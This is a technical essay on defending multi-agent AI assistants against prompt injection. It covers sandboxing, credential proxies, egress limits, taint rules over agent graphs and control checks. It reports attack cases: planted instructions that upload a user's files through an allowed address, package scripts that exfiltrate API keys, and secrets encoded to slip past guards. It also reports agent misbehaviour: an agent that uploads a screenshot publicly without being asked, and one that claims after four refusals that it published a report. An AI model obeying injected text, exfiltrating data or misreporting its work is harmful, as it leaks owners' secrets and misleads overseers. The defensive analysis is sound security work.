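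Several settings make an escape harder. Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, such as the power to reconfigure the network, and the owner can remove all of them from the container. The owner can also run the agent under an unprivileged account and prevent its processes from gaining privileges through setuid programs, which run with the rights of the account that owns the program file, no matter who starts them.

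A system-call filter blocks some requests to the kernel. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, and an owner can write a stricter one. Each blocked call removes one way to attack the kernel, but the filter has to allow many of the others because ordinary programs need them.

Mounts determine which of the owner's files the attacker can read or damage. A read-only mount stops the attacker from changing files but not from stealing them. Anthropic warns that a code directory often contains secrets, such as passwords in a settings file or a token for a package registry, and suggests copying only the necessary source files into the container.

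### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

An owner who doesn't want to depend on the host's kernel has two common alternatives. gVisor intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so few reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several. The speeds in this table come from Anthropic.

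| Isolation | What the attacker must break to reach the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | the host's kernel, through any call the filter allows | little slowdown |
| gVisor | gVisor's own code, then the host's kernel through limited access | almost nothing for pure computation; simple system calls take about twice as long; heavy opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
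| Virtual machine | the hypervisor or the virtual devices it provides | a second kernel to start and run, though Firecracker, a lightweight type, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

gVisor's worst case matters for the worker, because installing packages and building software involve opening many small files. A whole job would slow down by much less than those operations do, since the worker also spends time waiting for the model. NVIDIA makes the same point about virtual machines, whose extra cost is often modest beside that of the model calls.

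NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree slightly about whether gVisor or a full virtual machine is safer. NVIDIA prefers a virtual machine and treats gVisor as an intermediate measure with potentially weaker guarantees. Anthropic rates both as excellent when correctly set up, but cautions that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and device software.

For the attacker in the running example, this choice probably matters less than the network settings, because an attacker who can upload the workspace has little reason to use a kernel exploit. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but considers three other controls mandatory: restricting outbound connections, blocking writes outside the workspace and blocking writes to configuration files.

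### How NanoClaw confines the worker

NanoClaw starts one Docker container for each active session and removes it afterwards. According to NanoClaw's *Container lifecycle*, the gateway reassembles the agent's settings and mounts at every start. The gateway kills the container if the agent shows no sign of progress, normally after 30 minutes, but sets no limit on total running time, so a hijacked agent that stays busy can keep running. The agent's processes end when the container is removed, but the mounted folders remain, and notes planted in them can reach the next session.

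NanoClaw runs the container under an unprivileged account, without Linux capabilities. Its makers removed the setuid privilege from every standard program in the image. An owner can't switch off these protections for an individual agent. NanoClaw caps the number of processes at 2,048, but limits on processor time and memory are unset by default, so a runaway program could slow the whole host.

The attacker's program would find no home directory, no SSH keys and no Docker socket. Programs send commands to Docker through this socket, and a process that can use it can start a new container with any host directory mounted. An owner who mounted the socket in the container for convenience would undo most of the other protections.

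NanoClaw relies on an ordinary container, so the host's kernel remains exposed. Its code can now accept a different runtime, but the project ships only the Docker one. An owner who wants a stronger boundary could run the whole installation in a virtual machine. That would protect the physical computer but not the gateway, which would be inside the same virtual machine as the agents.

### How the worker can use a key without reading it

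The worker needs credentials for code hosting and for its model provider, but NanoClaw keeps the keys out of the container. A program on the host, the credential proxy, holds them. When the worker sends a request, the proxy intercepts it, looks up the key for the destination, inserts it and forwards the request. Some tools won't start without a credential file, so they get one containing a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests.

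Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before it can add a key, and the container must trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it holds every key in one place. In March, NanoClaw's Gavriel Cohen announced that an outside product would replace the project's own proxy, which had held every secret in memory (*NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault*, 2026). NanoClaw once let owners opt out and put raw keys in the container, but it has since removed that option and now rejects sessions whose environment contains raw keys.

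This arrangement prevents the attacker from copying a key and using it elsewhere later, but the attacker's program can still use the key through the proxy. If the worker is allowed to push code to the project's repository, the attacker's program can too, because the proxy will add the owner's key to the request. The proxy also can't protect a password that the owner left in the workspace.

The owner can require a person to approve each use of a key. The proxy then holds the request open while an administrator decides, and refuses it if nobody can be reached. But without a structured summary, the approval card shows only the type of request and the address, which would look the same for a genuine fix and a malicious one. Approvers also stop paying attention. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests.

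### Why a proxy setting leaves the network open

Programs in a container usually find the proxy through an environment variable, a named setting they can read when they start, but they don't have to use it. Common tools such as curl, pip, npm and git do, although the built-in web request function in Node.js, a JavaScript runtime, ignores it by default. An attacker's program can also ignore it and connect directly to any address on the internet. The proxy doesn't add a key to that request or record it, but the request can still include the contents of the workspace.

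NanoClaw's optional egress lockdown removes the direct route to the internet. It attaches the container to an internal Docker network where only the credential proxy can forward traffic. The agent can't change this from inside the container because it lacks the capability to reconfigure networks. If NanoClaw can't set up the lockdown, it doesn't start the agent.

Anthropic recommends a similar design, in which the container has no network and a mounted socket connects it to a proxy on the host. The owner can also redirect all outbound traffic to a proxy at the network level, so that programs don't have to be configured to use it.

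NanoClaw leaves lockdown off by default because lockdown breaks any program that ignores the proxy setting, and a new user would probably think the installation was broken. The worker in the example would lose little, since its package manager and version control tool both support proxies. NanoClaw advises owners to turn lockdown on when an agent deals with untrusted people or has valuable credentials. The worker has valuable credentials, and the reader's reports indirectly expose it to strangers.

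Lockdown forces traffic through the proxy but doesn't limit which sites the proxy may contact. For that, the owner needs an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations. If the proxy checks only the site name at the start of an encrypted connection, a program may still be able to name a permitted site and reach a different one behind the same service. NVIDIA says owners should also restrict name lookups, because a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up.

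### What goes inside the sandbox

NanoClaw runs the whole agent in a container, while OpenClaw's sandbox holds only the tools. The OpenClaw gateway, which starts each tool, always runs on the host. The sandbox is off by default, so the worker's shell would also run on the host. An owner can turn the sandbox on for every session or for all but the agent's main session, and can give each agent or each session its own container.

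The option that exempts the main session from the sandbox suits an owner who worries about strangers in group chats, since group sessions stay sandboxed. It protects less well against a poisoned web page. If the owner requests the library upgrade in the main session, the reader's report arrives there too, and the false setup step runs on the host.

OpenClaw's Docker sandbox is strict once the owner enables it. It has no network, no Linux capabilities and a read-only system, and by default it can't access the agent's real workspace. The upgrade would fail there because the package manager couldn't download anything. To install system software during setup, the owner has to allow network access, a writable system and the administrator account, unless they build the software into the image beforehand. OpenClaw also has an "elevated" mode that runs chosen commands outside the sandbox. Its documentation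 describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

| System | What runs inside | Boundary | Outside network by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw | the whole agent | Docker container | open |
| OpenClaw, default | nothing | none | the host's own |
| OpenClaw, Docker sandbox enabled | the agent's tools | Docker container | none |
| Claude Code, sandbox enabled | shell commands | operating-system limits on a process | denied |
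| Claude Cowork | code that the agent runs | virtual machine | approved sites only |

Anthropic chose each product's boundaries partly according to who uses it. Claude Code is for developers, who can usually judge a shell command, so at first it requested permission for each risky action. Users stopped reading the requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox that lets commands read files and write in the workspace but denies network access. Permission requests fell by 84%. Cowork is for office workers, who shouldn't have to judge commands, so it uses a virtual machine. On the claude.ai website, code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, which protects the user's computer but also prevents the code from working on files there.

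Cowork's first version kept the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so no program outside had the authority to make exceptions. But when the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host, left only code execution inside, and judged the loss of security minimal. Isolation also means that the intrusion-detection software companies run on employees' computers can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so companies have to collect its logs afterwards.

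Even a strong boundary around each agent leaves open the channels the agents share. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration on the gVisor project's website, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and connected them to one chat server. The OpenClaw agent ran as administrator inside its sandbox but did not have administrator powers on the host. Perot and Chen left the chats open to anyone to simplify the demonstration, and they warn against doing so in real use.

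Their agent also uploaded a screenshot to the internet without being asked. It couldn't display the image, which showed a web page, in the chat window, so it put it on a temporary image-hosting site and replied with the link. The page was public and no attacker was involved, but if the screenshot had shown a private document, the upload would have leaked it even with gVisor working correctly.

### How data leaves through a permitted site

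A container applies the same limits to a sincere action and an injected one. Network rules have this weakness too.

Anthropic learned from an outside researcher's report that an attacker could use an allowed address to take files out of Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so the service's address was on the allowlist. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy checked the destination and let the files through.

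Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function at that address. Its repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to the virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy Anthropic had built itself failed, while the hypervisor and gVisor did not, which is a reason for owners to be wary of writing their own proxy.

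The security company Lasso found the same weakness in NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026 as a safer way to run OpenClaw. NemoClaw places the agent in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, the sandbox blocks every outbound connection that the owner hasn't listed. The rules also specify which programs can contact each site, so allowing the version control tool to contact GitHub doesn't allow other programs to do so.

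*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes two tests in which an agent installed a package for an ordinary programming project, and the package ran the attacker's script during installation. In one test, the script sent the agent's configuration file, which contained API keys in plain text, to the attacker through GitHub. In the other, the script tried different programs and sites until it found a combination that worked, then sent out part of the command history through the chat service Discord. It also added an instruction to SOUL.md, the agent's character file. OpenClaw recognised the GitHub script as malicious only after the data had been sent, and never flagged the other script.

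The scripts violated none of the sandbox's rules. NVIDIA told Lasso that the findings were outside its disclosure programme, since NemoClaw is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection. The sandbox did confine the damage, because the scripts never reached the host. An owner might accept that result if the sandbox held only expendable data, but not if it held API keys.

Lasso sells protection for AI systems. Pearl tested an early release of NemoClaw after making four changes by hand, such as adding a missing program and allowing another to contact Discord. Pearl considers these changes normal setup, and later versions include most of them. Because of the changes, the tests are weak evidence about NemoClaw's original defaults, but the argument about permitted sites is unaffected.

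TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* says the model changed the character file because it obeyed hidden instructions. In Pearl's own account, the installation script changed the file. The difference affects the choice of defence, because a more resistant model might have declined to install the package, but its resistance would not have mattered once the script was running.

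In the running example, an allowlist with only the code-hosting site and the package registry would still let the worker send data out through either one, because both accept uploads. The owner could limit the registry to downloads and the code-hosting site to the project's own repository. NanoClaw's proxy may already stop an attacker from using their own login, since it replaces the login on requests to any service the owner has connected. But the attacker's program could still use the owner's account to publish private files where anyone can read them.

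A sandbox can also depend on something outside it. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* describes a NemoClaw flaw that Oasis Security disclosed in August 2026. One visit to a malicious website could give an attacker control of the model server on the developer's computer. The agent's files and network remained isolated, but the attacker could control the model that decided what the agent did.

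### Combining a sandbox with a guard

If a sandbox can't distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, an owner might add a guard, a program that inspects each action the model proposes before it runs. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) describe testing a sandbox with a guard in November 2026. Their agent did small programming jobs using Gemma 4, which ran on their own computer. Some jobs required sending a status report to an approved service. In the attacks, a project file or tool result contained planted instructions to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to that report.

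The sandbox had no network access, so a third component, the mediator, ran on the host and sent any web request that the guard approved. The guard checked only the request's destination. In the strictest configuration, the mediator also refused any request that contained a complete line from a file of secrets.

The study included a pilot of 110 runs and a larger set of 300, covering every task twice in each configuration. An attack counted as harmful if a secret reached either of two test servers, the agent contacted the unauthorised server, or a protected file changed.

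| Configuration | Harmful attacks, pilot | Harmless jobs done, pilot | Harmful attacks, larger set | Harmless jobs done, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

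The sandbox stopped every attack, but it also stopped every job that needed the network. The mediator let those jobs run again, but it also let secrets out by the same route. The line check had no failures against the pilot's attacks. In the larger set it failed twice, in repeated runs of a single task, when the agent sent a secret's value without the name that preceded it in the file.

Singh and Srinivasa then repeated the experiment with existing products, using SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. SafeAgents scans each request and can refer doubtful ones to a second model, the judge. In 80 runs, none of the 12 attacks on OpenShell alone had a harmful outcome. With SafeAgents and a mediator added, two of the seven attacks that could be scored had harmful outcomes. In both, the agent had encoded the secret and the scan found nothing that called for a referral, so the request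 never reached the judge.

That result bears on Pearl's proposal in TechTalks to check outgoing data against the user's request. A fast check would first look for data from sensitive files, and a small model would judge the unclear cases. Focusing on outgoing data is sensible because an owner can restore a damaged file but can't recall leaked data. But if the fast check wrongly clears an outgoing request, the model won't review it.

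A stricter rule, which let the mediator deliver only a fixed public message, worked better on one small task. The first version blocked both attacks but also both harmless reports, because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected form. A version that accepted several forms of line break blocked both attacks and delivered both reports. The rule suits a status report whose content the owner can specify in advance, but it couldn't handle a summary of release notes.

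A stolen secret could appear in the controls' own logs as an approved request to an approved service, so those logs would have been poor evidence in these experiments. Singh and Srinivasa instead examined what reached the test servers and which files had changed. Their automatic check still missed three encoded secrets in a separate set of 72 runs. They found these secrets only by decoding the messages later. In the fixed-message test, the agent claimed after all four refusals that it had published the report.

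Twelve of the 80 runs have no score because the judge failed to return a readable verdict. SafeAgents blocked those requests, as it should when its judge fails, but the researchers couldn't count the blocks as correct decisions. They hadn't saved the judge's replies, so they replayed the requests. The same twelve failed again because the judge reached its 256-token limit before giving a verdict. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it voted to block all twelve.

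These experiments show that a sandbox with no harmful outcomes can start to leak when someone adds a delivery service to make it useful. Singh and Srinivasa built the mediator themselves, so the results don't show that any product's mediator has this flaw. The experiments also used one model and attacks that didn't adapt to the defences. If the runs were independent, zero harmful outcomes in 36 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, so the true rate could be higher.

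The gateway in the running example is a delivery service of this kind, because it passes on the reader's report without checking the content.

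## Which agents should be allowed to pass content to which?

An owner can also limit an attacker by deciding which messages the gateway will deliver. This is hard to decide one pair of agents at a time, because looking at a pair doesn't show where the content came from. For example, the reader and the worker both belong to the owner, but a message from the reader to the worker can carry text from a stranger's blog post. A map of the whole system shows these longer routes.

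### The taint rule

The system can be drawn as a graph with a node for every agent, shared folder, memory store and chat channel, and an arrow, called an edge, wherever content can pass from one node to another. An edge is endorsed if the content must first go through a defined step after which the system may treat it as safe for a stated use. A node is tainted if it takes in content directly from an untrusted source, or if it has an unendorsed edge from a tainted node. The rule is that no privileged agent may be tainted.

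The definition of taint refers to itself, so the owner has to apply it in rounds. The first round marks every node that reads an untrusted source. Each later round marks every node with an unendorsed edge from a marked one, and the process ends when a round adds nothing. In symbols, let S be the nodes marked in the first round, and for any set of nodes X let

F(X) = S ∪ {v : some u in X has an unendorsed edge to v}.

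The tainted set T is the least fixed point of F, which is the smallest set for which F(T) = T. The definition specifies the smallest because other sets can also satisfy the equation. For example, if two agents exchange messages and neither can receive anything from outside, marking both as tainted would satisfy it, since each would then receive content from a tainted agent. Marking neither also satisfies it and is correct, because no outside content can reach them.

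In the running example, the first round marks the reader and the second marks the worker. The worker has a shell, so the system breaks the rule. The owner could comply by removing the edge between them, endorsing it, or taking away the worker's shell.

Adding an edge can taint nodes several steps away, and it never makes a tainted node clean. Suppose the owner lets a third agent, which keeps the project's calendar, send reminders to the worker. That edge is harmless until someone connects the calendar agent to a public mailbox, which taints the worker too. The owner therefore has to recompute the labels after every change, including changes that don't directly involve the worker.

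The rule covers what could happen, so it flags the worker even if the reader has only ever fetched harmless pages. This fits the assumption that injection eventually succeeds. It also means that two systems that fail the rule in the same way can carry very different risks.

### Edges that are easy to miss

Dangerous content often travels in the reply, from the agent that was called back to the agent that called it. Owners usually think about which agent may call which, and a configuration file records it that way. When the worker asks the reader a question, the map therefore needs one edge for the question and another for the answer.

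A shared file needs its own node, with edges from every agent that can write it and to every agent that can read it. Memory works the same way, except that the edge leads to later sessions of the same agent. The worker's upgrade notes, written on Monday and opened on Tuesday, followed such a route.

Different people's chats with a bot can also share more content than its owner expects. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that the configuration default puts all private messages to the bot into one session, so text from one person stays in the context when another person writes. The setup program normally chooses a separate session for each sender, which keeps the conversations apart, but they can still influence one another if the sessions share a folder.

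Agents may also be able to create edges, as in the OpenClaw configuration flaw that OSV lists. The map should include every edge an agent can add, unless the owner removes the agent's ability to add it.

Finally, the owner has to decide which sources are untrusted. The worker in the example has outside access for packages and code hosting, and strangers write much of the text on those sites. Strictly, this taints the worker in the first round, whatever the reader does. An owner who runs a library's code already has to trust its authors, so it would be reasonable to trust its release notes too. This argument does not cover projects on the same site whose code the owner does not run.

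### Two published designs

IT-Huset's community guide to OpenClaw contains two designs that separate web search from the shell. The *Recommended Configuration* uses two agents, main and search. Main handles the owner's chats, has the shell, and asks search to look things up. The *Hardened Multi-Agent Architecture* moves the shell to a third agent, called computer, so main has to ask computer to run commands.

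| Design and agent | Main tools | Outside content it reads directly | Content it receives from other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents: main | shell, files, memory, browser, chat, messages to agents | web pages; packages and code fetched through the shell | search's replies, chats, its own files and memory |
| Two agents: search | web search, web fetch, messages to agents | web pages | main's questions |
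| Three agents: main | files, memory, chat, messages to agents | none | replies from search and computer, chats, its own files and memory |
| Three agents: computer | shell, files, memory, browser, messages to agents | web pages; packages and code fetched through the shell | main's tasks, search's replies, its own files and memory |
| Three agents: search | web search, web fetch, messages to agents | web pages | questions from main and computer |

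The configuration gives the search agent an empty list of agents it may call. A map drawn from these lists would show no connection from the search agent to the main agent, even though the design exists to return search results to the main agent. IT-Huset's *Phase 5 — Web Search Isolation* describes this return of results and allows the two agents up to five turns of discussion.

Text from one session can also reach another through files on disk. In the two-agent design, each person who writes to main gets a separate session, but main's sandboxed sessions share one container and one writable workspace. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it also prompts the agent to save lasting notes to memory. The map therefore treats main as a single node.

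The labels are based on the assumption that only the owner can write in the chats. The table shows each design as published, then a stricter version in which the agent with the shell can't read anything from outside on its own.

| Design | Tainted in round one | Added in round two | Tainted agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, as published | search, main | none | main |
| Two agents, no browser or downloads for main | search | main | main |
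| Three agents, as published | search, computer | main | computer |
| Three agents, no browser or downloads for computer | search | main, computer | computer |

All four versions break the rule. In the published versions, the browser alone is enough to break it. IT-Huset gives conflicting accounts of whether the network allowlist limits which pages the browser can open, but the agent is tainted either way because the list includes GitHub, where anyone can publish text. The guide explains that withholding the browser would gain little, because an agent with a shell and a network connection could install one. This is a fair argument for giving the agent the browser, and also a reason to count that agent as tainted.

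The three-agent design doesn't lengthen the shortest route from a web page to a shell, because the computer agent can question the search agent directly. Its instructions tell it to do so whenever it needs a web page, so an attacker's text still passes through only the search agent before reaching the computer agent. Removing that link would leave a longer route, in which the search agent replies to the main agent and the main agent gives the computer agent a task.

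### What the guide's check covers

The search agent's message still counts as unendorsed, even though IT-Huset screens it with a check called content-guard. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the message and blocks it if it appears to contain an injection. If the check can't run, OpenClaw drops the message. This should stop some attacks, but the guide describes the check as probabilistic, and it may well miss an injection written as a believable setup step.

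The check also covers only one route by which web content can reach main. IT-Huset warns that main could bypass content-guard if it could fetch web pages directly, and tells owners to remove that tool. But main keeps the browser, which could bypass content-guard in the same way. According to IT-Huset's list of tool groups, main also has a tool for reading session histories. If the gateway lets main use it to open the search agent's history, main can read the same web content without the check.

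It is also unclear whether content-guard checks search results on the main route. It runs just before an agent uses the messaging tool. According to one passage in the guide, the search agent uses that tool to return its results, but according to another, OpenClaw announces them in the caller's chat. If the second account is correct, the check may receive only the main agent's question. An owner can test this by putting a harmless phrase on a page and seeing whether the check receives it.

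### What the third agent achieves

The split between main and computer has benefits. Chat messages go to main, which has no shell, so an attacker who fools main still has to get a second agent to act. Computer has no chat connection and no tool for posting to chats, and main's container has no network. The three-agent design also runs every session of main and computer in a container, whereas the two-agent design leaves the operator's own session with main on the host.

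The guide calls messages between agents the "dominant residual risk", because a compromised main agent can send any content to the computer agent. The computer agent's tool restrictions and written instructions offer some protection, but according to the guide they "rely on LLM compliance rather than hard enforcement". If both agents are compromised, the network allowlist still limits where the computer agent can send data.

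The third agent is probably worth the extra work for an owner who mainly fears strangers in a chat. It helps much less against a poisoned web page, because that attack doesn't need to start in the chat.

The rule also flags the tool-less reader that OpenClaw's manual recommends, if its summary is free text and the main agent has a shell. OpenClaw's strictest sample configuration complies by removing the shell, the file tools and messages between agents. The owner is then supposed to restore tools one by one for trusted agents, and has to repeat the calculation each time.

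### Dividing the trifecta among agents

A hijacked search agent can receive private data, because main has private files and can put their contents in a question. IT-Huset argues that a hijacked search agent can do little harm because it has no files and nothing worth stealing, but that is true only of the search agent considered alone.

Suppose a poisoned page gets the search agent to return a report containing an instruction for the main agent to look up an address with a project key added to the end. The main agent reads the key and asks the search agent to fetch the address, and the request delivers the key to the attacker's server. The guide uses this same trick, putting a secret in a web address, to explain why the main agent shouldn't have web access. The allowlist around the main agent's container doesn't block the request because the search agent runs outside that container.

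Apart from main's browser, the design had split the trifecta between the two agents, but letting them send each other free text recombined it. On the map, data theft is possible if a tainted agent can read private data and a path leads from that agent to the outside.

The three-agent design's network-guard plugin is a partial remedy. It restricts web fetches to a list of domains, which would block the attacker's address. But if the owner applies it to the search agent, that agent can read pages only from those few sites, which rules out much of its research.

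Main can also leak data without either of the other agents, because it still has the tool for sending chat messages. OpenClaw's documentation says that agents with this tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. This contradicts the guide's claim that a compromised main agent in the three-agent design has "no exfiltration path" because its container has no network.

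### Applying the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's trifecta into a design limit. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs (A), access sensitive systems or private data (B), and change state or communicate externally (C). If a job needs all three without a fresh context window, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

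C is broader than the third element of the trifecta. A worker can always change something through its shell, so it has C even without a network. Meta's rule therefore covers the deleted directory that the trifecta misses, if the directory counts as a sensitive system.

The rule allows the running example when it is applied to each agent's tools, even though the blog post can still reach the shell. Each agent has two properties, which is within the limit. The reader has A and C because it reads the web and sends requests to it. The worker has B and C because it has the workspace and a shell, and it never opens a web page.

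Counting the properties of the whole system instead would be too strict, because nearly every useful collection of agents would fail. A reader and a worker with no route between them would fail, for example, because together they have all three properties, even though no attack could pass from one to the other.

A better reading keeps the count for each agent but uses the taint labels to decide whether an agent has A. The worker then has A as soon as the reader can message it, which brings its total to three, so it needs supervision under the rule. Meta's post doesn't discuss messages between agents, but one of its examples supports this reading. An internal coding agent has B and C, and Meta prevents it from having A by filtering all data that enters its context window by author. That filter would catch a stranger's text even if a trusted colleague had passed it on.

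Meta also lets an agent change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it may start with web access and later gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. This prevents data theft, but an attacker's text that the agent read before the switch can still distort its work afterwards. Starting a new session removes property A only if the agent can't open tainted notes in that session.

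The Rule of Two is more permissive than the taint rule in one useful case. It allows a tainted agent to have a shell that can't reach anything sensitive, such as one in a disposable test environment. The owner can get the same result under the taint rule by classifying such a shell as unprivileged. The owner also has to consider the shell's output, because a program built in a disposable container is no longer contained once the owner runs it on another computer.

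Meta says the rule supplements older principles and warns that it does not address less serious outcomes of injection, such as false information in an answer. It also warns that supervision fails if the user confirms without reading.

### Safer shapes, and the work they rule out

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sorts injections by how far they can spread: within one session, into an agent's memory, into another agent through a message, or into any agent that reads the same shared state. He notes that separating an exposed model from a privileged one works only if the interface between them is extremely tight. An owner who can't make it that tight has to change which agents can pass content to which.

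In a one-way flow, the worker may send questions to the reader, but the reader answers only to the owner. The worker then stays clean if it has no other source of outside text, but it can't use the reader's findings unless the owner passes them on. An owner who pastes the reader's report into the worker's chat restores the path from reader to worker. The path from worker to reader also needs care, because it connects an agent with private files to one with web access. A clean worker won't send private data on an attacker's behalf, but it may include a confidential detail in a question by mistake.

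**Separate deployments per audience.** OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per gateway. If several people can message an agent that has tools, they share its authority, and the session name only routes messages. For people who don't trust one another, the manual calls for separate gateways and credentials, preferably with separate operating system accounts or computers. The owner in the example could run one assistant for private work and another for the contributors' chat, so an attack in the chat couldn't reach the private files. But a contributor's bug report then couldn't trigger a repair by the private worker, and the public assistant couldn't answer from the owner's notes. The private assistant would also still be exposed to attacks in the web pages it reads.

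In July 2026, Red Hat published a design for investigating service failures that uses a fresh worker for each task. A coordinating model, Claude, runs in Anthropic's cloud and delegates to three agents on the company's own servers. One reads performance measurements, one searches logs and one looks through records of past incidents. Each agent gets a new sandbox with its own network rules, and the system destroys the sandbox when the agent finishes. The demonstration used simulated data but real sandboxes and network rules.

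In Red Hat's example attack, a malicious log entry hijacks the log agent, and the post describes the damage as limited to that agent's sandbox. This is correct for files and network access, but the log agent returns a free-text summary to the coordinator, which delegates by issuing shell commands. On the map, the first round taints the log agent, the second taints the coordinator, and the third taints the other two agents through the tasks the coordinator writes for them. The post mentions no limit on what else the coordinator may run in that shell. If there is none, the hijacked coordinator might be able to run commands in the program that creates the sandboxes and sets their network rules.

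Starting each task in a fresh sandbox therefore stops content from passing between tasks, but agents can still exchange messages within a task. This suits short jobs whose output a person will read, but not the worker in the running example, which needs to keep its project files after the session ends.

The permitted routes between agents should not form cycles. If content can travel from one agent to a second and back again, tainting either one taints the other, so they always have the same label. The same applies to any larger group in which every agent can reach every other. Cycles also let an attacker adapt. In the guide's five-turn exchange, a compromised search agent learns how main responded and can adjust its next message. Without cycles, taint spreads only downstream, and the owner can place the privileged agents upstream of anything that reads the web.

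A strict ban on cycles would prevent agents from asking each other questions and getting answers. The worker couldn't ask what changed in the new version, and an orchestrator couldn't react to an error. The ban also wouldn't stop an attack that passes from the web to the reader to the worker, because that chain contains no cycle. Reducing the exchange from five turns to one gives the attacker fewer chances to adapt, but untrusted content can still reach the worker.

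In a **fixed workflow**, ordinary code decides which agent runs next, so nothing an agent reads can change the route. This would stop the attack in which Triedman and colleagues used a false error message to steer an orchestrator towards the agent that executes code. But if the workflow sends the reader's report to the worker, an attacker can reach the worker without changing the route. A fixed workflow suits a job that repeats in the same form, such as a weekly check for new versions. It can't handle a request that the owner didn't foresee or look for another way when a step fails.

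None of these arrangements can handle the whole library upgrade automatically. The worker has to learn something from the outside world, and the owner wants it to act on what it learns. The owner can remove routes that the job doesn't need, such as the reader's access to the chats or the contributors' access to private notes, but has to keep the one that carries the release notes.

### Containing an agent that has already failed

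If tainted content must travel towards a privileged action, the owner can put a check immediately before the action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, published in September 2026, tests this with four components. A Supervisor made of ordinary code calls the other three in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves documents, the Validator decides whether to approve the task, and the Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator both use the model Gemma 4.

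The Executor acts on a task only if it has a valid token and a policy oracle permits the action. The token is a digitally signed approval that can be used once, for that task only. The policy oracle is a separate program that looks up whether the proposed action may touch the listed resources, and it never reads the retrieved documents.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each one three times under every main condition. In the first attack, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and had the secret key, so its signatures were valid. In the second, the Researcher agent retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval.

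| Attack | Checks at the Executor | Unsafe tasks executed | Unsafe tasks where the Validator's review failed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | none | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval | token and policy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False claim in a document | none | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document | token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With both checks on, the forged approvals no longer led to any unsafe actions, even though the Validator remained completely compromised. The researchers had replaced the Validator outright, so the 100% failure of its review doesn't measure how easily it can be fooled.

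A further test, with 60 runs per condition, tried the two checks separately. The policy oracle alone did as well as both together, while the token alone did no better than no protection because the attacker could sign anything. As with signed notes, the signature shows only where an approval came from. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise distinguishes a valid credential from authority for a particular action. The researchers didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token might still be useful.

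The document attack is closer to the running example, and it failed even with no defence in place. The Validator treated the false claim as so suspicious that it rejected every unsafe task, along with about half of the safe ones. The checks can only refuse tasks that the Validator has approved, so they don't explain why the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 59.3% to 49.1%. The researchers attribute that drop to variation in the Validator's judgement. They then added another model call to remove such claims before the Validator read the document, and the share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. With this change, the Validator approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), and the Executor stopped all three.

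The study shows that a policy check can contain a compromised reviewer, for one model and a small set of tasks. It does not show a poisoned page travelling through the whole chain. In the main tests, the policy came from the same labels the researchers used to grade the results, which made a perfect score much easier to get. They repeated the attacks with a separate handwritten policy and still recorded no unsafe actions, but the same group had written both.

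The containment depends on the actions being narrow. The study has 13 action types, each with a stated set of resources, so a simple table can determine whether to allow an action. A shell offers only one action, running a command, which could do almost anything. To use this design, the owner in the example would have to replace the worker's shell with a few named operations, such as installing a given version of a library the project already uses. The policy could then refuse the attacker's setup step because it matches no operation, but the version number would still come from the reader's report.

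## What can pass from a tainted agent to a privileged one safely?

The owner in the running example has to keep the route from the reader to the worker, but can still decide what the gateway lets through. Endorsement always applies to a stated use. For example, a gateway could endorse a version number as the version to install, but that wouldn't make the rest of the reader's report safe to act on.

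The options in this table run from the strictest to the most permissive.

| What the worker receives | What an attacker can still do with it | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing by this route | everything the reader learned |
| One value from a fixed list | pick the wrong value | any answer that the list doesn't foresee |
| A record with typed fields | supply false values that fit the fields | any fact without a field |
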